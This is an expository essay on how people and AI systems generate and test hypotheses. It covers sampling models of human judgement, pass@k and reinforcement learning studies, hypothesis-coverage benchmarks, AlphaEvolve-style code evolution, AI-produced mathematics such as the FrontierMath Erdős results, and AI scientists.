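The person always moves to a new hypothesis if it is more probable than her current one, and sometimes moves if it is less probable. She compares only two at a time, so she never has to add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses, including those she hasn't thought of. If she continued indefinitely, the share of steps she spent on each hypothesis would match its correct probability. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that people stop early because thinking takes time and effort, and that stopping early causes many well-known biases.

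Suppose a patient's symptoms have four possible causes, and the correct probabilities are 48% for food poisoning, 2% for stomach cancer, 40% for a cold and 10% for tuberculosis. The probability of a stomach disease is then 50%. A doctor takes three steps, each time considering one of the other three causes at random, and reports the share of steps she spent on stomach diseases.

If the question mentions food poisoning, she starts there and is unlikely to move to a less probable cause, so her average answer is 57%. If the question mentions stomach cancer, she starts there and accepts whatever she thinks of next, which is twice as likely to be a chest disease as food poisoning, so her average answer is 43%. If the question mentions neither and she starts at each cause in proportion to its probability, her average answer is 50%. After a hundred steps, all three averages would be within half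 a percentage point of 50%.

The first of these errors is *subadditivity*. People give a higher probability to "food poisoning, stomach flu or any other stomach disease" than to "a stomach disease", although the two mean the same thing. When the named examples are unlikely, people make the opposite error, *superadditivity*, and give the longer description a lower probability. A model in which examples only remind people of possibilities they had missed can explain subadditivity but not superadditivity.

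*Anchoring* also comes from stopping early. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then guess what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. People who saw 10 gave lower answers. In the sampling model, the number on the wheel is the starting point and each new guess is close to the last. Someone who starts at 10, changes her guess by at most five points a step and stops after four steps can't get above 30.

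The model also accounts for the finding that people give lower probabilities to hypotheses they produced themselves than other people do when given the same hypotheses. According to the model, the person who produced a hypothesis considered several alternatives before reaching it, while the person who received it started with a good hypothesis and mostly stayed with it.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the model with questions about hidden objects in a scene. For example, some people were told that a scene contained a table and judged how likely it was to also contain "a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C". Others judged "a cannon, a cow, a canoe or any other object starting with C", or just "an object starting with C". In the first experiment, with 59 people, typical examples raised the estimates and odd ones lowered them, as the model predicts. In a second experiment,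 with 180 people, odd examples again lowered the estimates, but typical ones did not raise them.

If these errors come from stopping early, they should grow when people have less time or attention. The results were mixed. With 62 people under time pressure, faster answers showed more subadditivity but not significantly more superadditivity. With 69 people who had to remember digits while answering, superadditivity was greater than in the first experiment but subadditivity was not. There is therefore better evidence that the starting point matters than that time and attention work as the model predicts. People in these experiments also reported only probabilities, so the hypotheses they considered have to be inferred from the model.

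### Whether this amounts to a separate capacity

Brockbank and Walker found that an instruction to explain changed what people produced but had no clear effect on how they rated it. They say their findings support the claim that generation and evaluation are separable processes. The findings do support it in the sense that the instruction changed one process without clearly changing the other, but they don't show that people have a separate capacity for each step.

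The sampling model could produce the same results with a single process that both generates and evaluates rules. A story about height might make a ranking rule a more likely starting point, so that a student reaches it before she stops searching. The story wouldn't change how she compares two rules, so she would rate rules supplied to her as before. An experimenter would therefore find an effect on generation but none on evaluation.

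The chain has one part that proposes hypotheses and another that accepts or rejects them, so a defender of separate capacities can reply that a person could be good at one and bad at the other. This is possible, but the parts affect each other. If new proposals are usually close to the current hypothesis, someone who wrongly accepts a bad hypothesis will go on to think of more bad ones, and her poor judgement will look like a lack of good ideas.

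Cached values also connect the two steps. A cached value is a record of how earlier choices turned out, so people who have learned more accurately from their choices should also think of better options. In the months study, 132 rounds of practice were enough to change what came to mind. This supports the view that good candidates come from earlier learning plus search, with no special capacity for producing them. But this evidence applies most directly to options people already know, and nobody in the fishing experiment had a cached value for the rule "pointy shapes on the bottom" before thinking of it.

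A better test would measure the same people on several generation tasks and several evaluation tasks. If generation is a separate capacity, then among people who judge supplied options equally well, those who are better at thinking of rules should also tend to be better at thinking of diagnoses or ideas for dinner. Experiments that compare group averages can't show whether the same people do well across generation tasks.

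Bonawitz and Griffiths's results are weak evidence that generating and choosing are separate capacities in individual people. The 20 students who failed to find the rule for the blocks still rated it 4.9 out of 7 when they saw it, compared with 3.3 for the wrong rules, so they could recognise a rule they had not produced. The evidence is weak because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, even when a single program does both. The averages also imply that the students who found the rule rated it at about 6. Either the better generators were also better judges, or finding the rule made them more confident in it.

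Patients with brain damage could provide stronger evidence if some chose well among supplied options but couldn't produce good ones, and others showed the reverse. Morris and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Peters, Fellows and Sheldon in which patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, an area important for storing values, had trouble generating options. But if these patients had also lost the values they needed for choosing, the result would suggest that generating and choosing rely on the same store of values.

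## What language models can propose

Researchers can sample a language model's answers to one problem as many times as their computing resources allow, because each run starts with no record of the others. A psychologist can't get 256 fresh answers by asking someone the same question 256 times, because people remember what they said. Repeated sampling therefore shows what the generator produces much more directly than experiments on people can.

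A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. For a problem $x$, the probability of a complete answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A language model is a proposal distribution over every text it could write. The first round of training on a vast amount of existing text produces a *base model*, which tends to propose what people have written in similar contexts.

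Small differences in token probability compound over a long answer. If each of the 500 tokens in a solution has a probability of 0.99, the model writes that exact solution about once in 150 attempts. At 0.95, it does so about once in 140 billion. Many other texts may reach the same answer, though, so the model's chance of being right can be far higher than its chance of writing any one solution.

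### What pass@k measures

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 describes what a model usually produces, and pass@k for a large $k$ gives an idea of what it can produce at all.

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 problems. Model A has a 5% chance of solving each one. Model B has a 60% chance on 60 of them and never solves the other 40. By the formula for repeated trials, they score as follows:

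| Answers sampled per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 60% |

Model B is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, but model A is better for someone who can check hundreds of answers, because it has a much wider range.

### Learning from checked answers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers. One common version works like this:

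1. Sample a group of $G$ answers to one problem from the model.
2. Give each answer a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. Work out each answer's *advantage*, $\hat A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. (A tiny number added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.)
4. Adjust the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.
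5. Move on to the next problem with the adjusted model.

If one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26, so training pushes the model strongly towards the right answer. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model's chance of success is 1 in 1,000, all 16 answers fail about 98% of the time, and the problem must be sampled about 63 times on average to get a group with at least one right answer.

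Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model learns least from the hardest problems, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. But practice on other problems may help with a hard one, much as Schmidhuber's search program solved the Towers of Hanoi after learning an easier task. Partial credit also helps, because some wrong answers then score higher than others.

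### Whether training adds solutions

This kind of training makes right answers more frequent, but the base model may already have been able to produce all of them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pass@k before and after training. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six problem sets, ranging from school word problems to competition questions.

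The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$. As $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every set. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Training seems to have turned a model like A into one like B.

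Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest AIME problems the models had solved. Excluding one unclear case, the base model produced at least one sound solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six. They found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess would almost never pass all the tests, so guessing is unlikely to be the main explanation.

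A second, weaker argument uses *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers had low perplexity for the base model, and Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already have produced them. But the evidence comes from two problems with 16 answers each, and averaging over tokens hides large differences in how likely whole answers are. For answers of 1,000 tokens, a perplexity of 1.10 instead of 1.11 makes an answer about 8,500 times more likely.

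Yue and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the narrowing. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large $k$. Making the trained model choose tokens more randomly also helped a little but didn't close the gap.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat its base model at every $k$ tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that this method, called *distillation*, can add new ways of reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show how the larger model arrived at its solutions.

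### Why many failures cannot prove absence

No finite number of failures can show that a model is unable to produce a solution. If 256 independent answers are all wrong, we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per answer is below about 1.2%. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per answer would get all 256 wrong about 77% of the time.

A base model can in principle write any solution its vocabulary allows, because it gives every token at least a tiny probability. But the sampling settings may rule some solutions out. Yue and colleagues sampled each token only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. A solution that needed a less likely token could never appear, however many answers they sampled, although it might under other settings.

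The experiments are therefore better evidence about the reachable set than about the hypothesis space. Training enlarged that reachable set for someone who wants one answer but shrank it for someone who can check several hundred.

### Longer training and a curriculum

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that they trained their models too little. Cai and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues' own results suggest otherwise, since pass@256 kept falling as training continued, but they leave open whether much more training would reverse the trend.

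Cai and colleagues instead concentrated on problems at the edge of what a model could do. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. A stronger model then wrote solutions to a few of the problems that the original model had needed more than 32 attempts to solve or had not solved at all. The researchers trained the original model first on these solutions and then with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, each model they trained had been given between 60 and 103 of the stronger model's solutions.

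They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two years of the AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The scores for MATH500, the largest of the three sets, were:

| Model | Base | Ordinary training | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
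| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

Ordinary training raised pass@256 for three of the five models, so it does not always narrow a model's range.

In 538 cases across the five models, a base model failed a problem 256 times. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. The gain is probably real, because luck alone should produce about as many changes from solved to unsolved as from unsolved to solved, and only 38 cases seem to have changed from solved to unsolved.

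Cai and colleagues don't show that reinforcement learning finds new solutions by itself, because the teacher supplied some of them. They compare the whole curriculum with the base model and with ordinary training, so their results can't separate the teacher's contribution from that of the reinforcement learning that followed.

Some of their numbers are also odd. The base scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply about 53 unsolved problems, but the count of 538 includes 86 for that model. The DeepSeek model, which was built for long mathematical reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt before training, against 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A limit on answer length could have cut its reasoning short, in which case part of its improvement may have come from learning to finish in time.

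### Hints and strategies

Other researchers give the model help during training and remove it later. If a hint raises each answer's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the share of 16-answer groups with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 56%, which gives the model many more successes to learn from.

Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, placed two worked examples before about half of the training problems at first, then gradually reduced that share to zero. Their hardest test was Q, an unusual programming language for financial databases. The 7-billion-parameter model they used had been trained on a lot of Q code but could not yet solve any of the test problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote valid code 89% of the time but solved only 5.0% of the problems. After training with the examples, it wrote valid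 code 81% of the time but solved 26.3% of the problems. Showing the model examples before reinforcement learning had raised its success rate only to 0.4%, so most of the improvement came from the training.

The method also improved results for two 3-billion-parameter models on each of five small puzzles. But when Agashe and colleagues switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm, one of the models did worse on two of the puzzles with the examples than without them. On a task about rotating and flipping grids of numbers, its success rate fell from 8.7% to 1.7%.

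A hint can be much shorter than a worked example. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, had a language model suggest two techniques for each problem, such as "generating functions", without solving it. They added one of these to about half of the prompts when sampling answers. With eight answers per problem in training, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.9% correct on the first attempt across five sets of mathematics problems. With ordinary training, the model scored 45.4% with eight answers per problem, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64. Suggesting different approaches therefore worked as well as sampling four times as many answers. Randomly chosen techniques worked better than those ranked most helpful, which suggests that the benefit came more from variety than from good advice.

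Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, gave a copy of a language model the right answer and asked it to write the reasoning. They then trained the original model to predict what the copy, with that reasoning in view, would write next. After ten hours of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 82.9% on chemistry questions, compared with 73.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On biology questions the difference was only 0.9 points. The reasoning comes from the model itself, so this method relies less on a teacher than the curriculum does. However, a model that already knows the answer can write a bad argument that still reaches it.

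These three studies mostly report accuracy at the first attempt, so they give little evidence about whether training lets a model solve problems that its base version would fail hundreds of times. Lee and colleagues tested larger values of $k$, and their model beat one with ordinary training at every value they tested. But they compared two trained models, and the dispute is about whether a trained model can beat its base model.

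All these training experiments used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The strongest models are much larger and have more varied training, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may not occur in them, or may be worse. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies seldom release the base versions of their best models.

### Finding every explanation

Pass@k requires only one right answer, but a scientist often wants several explanations that fit the same data. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how many correct hypotheses a model can find in problems where the full set is known and finite. In one task, the model sees a pile of blocks from above and has to propose how high each stack is. If three stacks are visible and each can be one, two or three blocks high, there are 27 correct answers. In another, the model learns which parts of a system respond when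 each part is disturbed, and has to propose which parts affect which. In the third, it has to propose logical formulas that link the traits of two parents to those of their offspring.

In most tests, each model made as many proposals as there were correct hypotheses. Chen and colleagues then calculated three scores:

- *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit the data.
- *Uniqueness* is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal.
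- *Coverage* (which they call recovery) is the share of all the correct hypotheses that the model found.

On the hardest version of the logic task, the scores for five of the seven models were:

| Model | Validity | Uniqueness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 50% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 49% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37% | 24% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 21% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 14% | 11% |

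GPT-4o's proposals fitted the data slightly more often than GPT-5's, but GPT-4o found less than a third as many of the correct hypotheses because it kept repeating itself. A test that required only one valid hypothesis would not have shown this difference.

The best models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, did much better on the other two tasks, covering at least 95% of the correct hypotheses in the original versions. Chen and colleagues then gave them larger problems, with 160 correct hypotheses in the task about causes and 125 in the one about blocks. Every proposal still fitted the data, but coverage fell to between 58% and 79%.

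Chen and colleagues explain the repetition with a simple model of independent sampling. If ten of 160 correct hypotheses have 99% of the probability, 160 samples will yield, on average, at most those ten plus $160 \times 0.01 = 1.6$ others, or about 7% of the set.

Independent sampling can't fully explain the best models' coverage. Even if all 160 hypotheses were equally likely, 160 independent samples would find only about 63% of them on average, and 27 samples would be extremely unlikely to cover nearly all of a set of 27. The models probably did better because they could see their earlier proposals, which Chen and colleagues include in the input for each new one. GPT-5 still covered only 71% of the set of 160, so 29% of its proposals were repeats, which a simple program would have caught by checking the list of earlier proposals.

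Asking for more proposals did not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number on the hard logic task, Claude Opus 4's coverage rose by 1.8 percentage points, GPT-4o's fell by 1.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 9.9. Changing how randomly the models chose their tokens made no consistent difference either.

The models were strongly biased toward simple formulas. In one comparison, none of the seven found any correct formula with more than three logical operations. Chen and colleagues then asked the models for formulas of each length separately. Grok-4 found 17% of the complicated ones, and overall coverage rose for four of the seven models, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. The method also requires knowing how many correct hypotheses there are of each length, which a scientist usually would not know.

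A preference for simple formulas is less harmful than the scores make it look. Chen and colleagues count "$x$" and "$x$ and ($x$ or $y$)" as different hypotheses because they describe different mechanisms, but the two give the same answer for every input. With two yes/no inputs there are only 16 possible patterns of answers, so a model that leaves out longer formulas may not miss any predictions.

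### Explanations that predict different things

*GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing what hypotheses predict. Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. The rule might be "reverse the digits", "divide the number by itself" or "always answer 1". All three fit, but for the input 12 the first rule gives 21 and the other two give 1. Those two differ only at zero, so having both adds very little variety.

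He et al. gave nine models 1,500 problems, each with one to four examples. Each model wrote hypotheses one at a time as short programs, with access to its earlier ones. It stopped after three programs that did not run, contradicted an example, or made at least 80% of the same predictions as earlier hypotheses. Of the 50,340 hypotheses, 17,835 (35%) fitted the examples, 28,159 (56%) contradicted at least one, and the rest were unusable.

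Among the open models, size was only weakly linked to variety. Llama-3.3-70B's valid hypotheses varied less than those of two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The comparison is imperfect because each model's variety score covers only its own valid hypotheses, and models may succeed on different problems. But it suggests that making a model larger won't automatically widen the range of hypotheses it proposes.

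Training that rewards variety may help. He et al. trained three small models to prefer usable programs to unusable ones, then valid hypotheses to invalid ones, and then hypotheses that added new predictions. Variety increased in all three models when the team adjusted the mix of these goals during training. The models remained weak, though, and Llama-3.1-8B's share of valid hypotheses rose from 0.2% to only 2.0%.

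### Recognising a right answer

A wide range of proposals is useful only if someone can tell which are good. Pass@k assumes a perfect judge, because it counts a problem as solved if even one of k answers is correct. Yue and colleagues found that, with six different training algorithms, the trained model's score at the first attempt was between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Using a perfect judge to pick from 256 of the base model's answers would therefore solve far more problems than taking the trained model's first answer.

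Without a judge, one option is to sample many answers and take the most common. But if the right answer appears in about 13 of 256 samples (5%) and one particular wrong answer appears in about 51 (20%), this method gives a wrong answer. The problem would still count as solved under pass@256, because at least one sample is correct.

A test that takes little computation can make up for many bad proposals. In He and colleagues' experiment, the 28,159 hypotheses that contradicted the data were all programs, and running each one on at most four examples was enough to reject it. The models proposed these programs even though they had been given the examples. This doesn't show that they couldn't check their proposals, because nobody asked them to do so before submitting.

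Checking an answer is not always much easier than producing one. In one of the puzzles Agashe and colleagues used, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and checking a combination takes a line of arithmetic. In another, the player spells a word backwards, and checking the answer takes about as much work as producing it. A model that can't reliably solve the spelling puzzle may be no better at checking answers to it.

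Many mathematics questions, including very hard ones, are like the spelling puzzle in that the answer alone gives little indication of whether it is right. If a model answers 613 to a competition problem, the program that marks it in training can compare that with the official answer, but a model working alone has to check the reasoning or solve the problem again.

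## Systems that pair a model's proposals with a test

A language model alone often can't identify which of its answers is right, so engineers connect it to a program that can. The model proposes candidates, such as pieces of code, proofs or hypotheses. The program scores them, and the best ones go into the prompt for the next round. The model's weights stay the same, but its proposal distribution changes, because a good solution in the prompt makes the model more likely to generate similar ones.

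### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built an early system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023 and a more capable one, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. An AlphaEvolve user writes a description of the problem, a complete but possibly very crude starting program, and a function that scores programs. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the system then repeats this cycle:

1. Pick a *parent* program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
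2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with any background from the user.
3. Ask a language model to improve the parent. The model usually writes each change as a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. Make the changes, which gives a new program.
5. Run the new program and score it, if possible on easy tests first, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
6. Store the new program and its score in the database.

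The database keeps a variety of good programs, because a search that kept only the best one could easily get stuck. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, generates most of the proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but stronger, occasionally adds better ideas.

For many mathematical problems, the candidates in AlphaEvolve's search are themselves generators, because each is a program that searches for the answer. Each new program might get the best answer so far and 1,000 seconds to improve it.

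AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but those don't work when applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Applying the new method five times multiplies two 1,024×1,024 matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

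*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and matched it for 38. It did worse on the other two. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems, where it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where the record had been 592.

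People chose these problems and put them into a form that AlphaEvolve could use. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it made discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

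### What each part contributes

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see what each contributed to its results on matrix multiplication and the problem of touching spheres. In the version without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time. Other versions left out the background information or, for matrix multiplication only, used a single small model. Each change made the results significantly worse.

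AlphaEvolve benefits from a stronger model, whereas FunSearch did no better with larger models. FunSearch worked on a single function of 10 to 20 lines and took millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

Evolution should help most when a solution takes several steps and each step raises the score, because the system can then save each improvement and build on it. Evolution adds much less when a single good answer can achieve most of the possible gain.

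Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that much simpler methods often do as well as code evolution. They compared two such methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, giving each method $20 per problem. Sampling programs independently and keeping the best matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of the programs that had run successfully in the previous round matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may account for some of the differences.

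On the touching spheres problem, the two simple methods reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues point out that models often build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one, so this problem should favour gradual improvement. AlphaEvolve probably also had a larger budget and more expert advice, so evolution may not explain the whole gap.

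Which programs go in the prompt can matter more than the scores shown beside them. In tests for *DeltaEvolve* (2026), hiding the scores from the model made little difference as long as the prompt contained good programs. Performance collapsed when random earlier programs replaced the good ones, even though the scores were visible. The evaluator seems to help here mainly by determining which examples the model imitates.

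Outside knowledge can also improve the proposals. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that searches the scientific literature for ideas before it writes code. The literature search raised the system's best score from 2.735 to 2.981 on a circle-packing task, but only from 0.797 to 0.815 on a task about predicting the properties of molecules.

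A much larger gain came from people changing the problem. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible bound in an uncertainty inequality, a result about waves. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three methods in the comparison reached the same figure. Gideoni and colleagues then enlarged the hypothesis space by reformulating the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. All three methods then reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The search could not have enlarged the space itself because the scoring function determined what counted as an answer.

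### What changes during a run

A higher score doesn't show whether a system has found a new idea or only adjusted an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the full records of 121 runs by four systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only the numbers in them, using an automatic tuning method and 24 tests per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program was at least as good as the best from the whole run. Ordinary tuning could therefore have replaced much of the later work.

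In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage of programs. The odds of raising the score were about 1.55 times as high for changes to a program's overall design as for other changes, but the models put more of their effort into adjusting numbers.

Pelleriti and colleagues also repeated the prompts behind 36 record-breaking programs, ten times each. The repeats almost never produced the same program, and their typical score was 76% of the original's. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, which seems too generous because a program with 76% of the new record score may be worse than the previous record holder. Some of the breakthroughs may have been lucky samples that the system kept.

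### Mathematics with the failures counted

Proofs are harder to score than programs because a proof that is nearly right may be worthless. Many systems therefore use *Lean*, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from the company's models on long-standing open problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the results came with Lean proofs but had not been peer reviewed. Mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem and judge whether the result mattered.

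OpenAI called the ten results "a selection", and a selection of successes doesn't show how often a system succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They created a set of 68 conjectures from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. All 68 were open in August 2026.

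Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five models performed on 68 conjectures. A model solves a conjecture by proving or disproving it in Lean. Epoch, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave each model one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

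Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| Others | 0 of 172 | – |

The two problems Astra solved in the original run were ones it could solve every time. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so they might have stayed unsolved however often Epoch repeated the original run. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

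Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project that reported its failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, which came from seven problems. Only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. The 353 were the statements that volunteers had already written in Lean, so they may have been easier or less important than Bloom's.

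In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

Bloom's list of 68 conjectures provides a fixed set of problems for judging part of this release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, and OpenAI's release accounted for many of these. Bloom had chosen the list in August, so OpenAI could not improve the figure by leaving out failures. But the figure doesn't show how many attempts the solutions took, what they cost or how much people helped.

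In Epoch's runs, the models worked without human guidance, but people had chosen the questions. Volunteers had written 50 of the formal statements. Epoch used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom checked them. The models only had to prove or disprove each conjecture.

### Whether a solution is new

A model that gives a correct solution may not have come up with it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found published solutions he didn't know about. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can produce the proof.

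A model can't copy a complete solution to a problem that is still open, but it may be unclear how original its solution is. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a solution may combine known techniques in a new way, and that experts can need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. They say many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known methods. They make exceptions for several famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved the conjecture.

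### Science, where tests are slow

Testing a scientific hypothesis may take weeks in a laboratory, so a system has to choose its tests carefully. Adam, an early robot scientist, did this for yeast genes. It stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and updated the hypotheses' probabilities.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. He led the project, so he isn't a neutral judge. He says people still usually choose the problem for a scientific prediction system, how to represent it and how to measure success. He also thinks nobody has yet worked out how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

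When tests are slow, researchers may ask experts to rate ideas instead. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas and to review both their peers' ideas and a language model's without knowing the source. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts', though slightly less feasible.

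The model's advantage disappeared when people tried the ideas out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, which came from either the model or a person. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas then scored higher on many measures. Newer models may have better ideas, but the result is also a reason to distrust reviewers' first impressions. A system that used them as its score would have favoured ideas that sounded better than they were.

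SHELDON, a system from October 2026, looks for new observations as well as new hypotheses. Joshi, Shethia and Lam (2026), in *SHELDON*, based it on Klahr and Dunbar's account of discovery as a search through both hypotheses and experiments. In each round, a language model does the following:

1. Examine the available material, and propose hypotheses and new observations to investigate.
2. Look for evidence for and against each hypothesis.
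3. Look for evidence that would distinguish between the hypotheses.
4. Improve the promising hypotheses and set the weak ones aside for a few rounds.

An observation that no current hypothesis explains can then prompt a new hypothesis. In one test, the system had to explain why an online shop was failing. It found when payment errors had begun while investigating one hypothesis, and an "invalid token" message while investigating another. In the next round, it combined the two observations into a new hypothesis about a payment failure.

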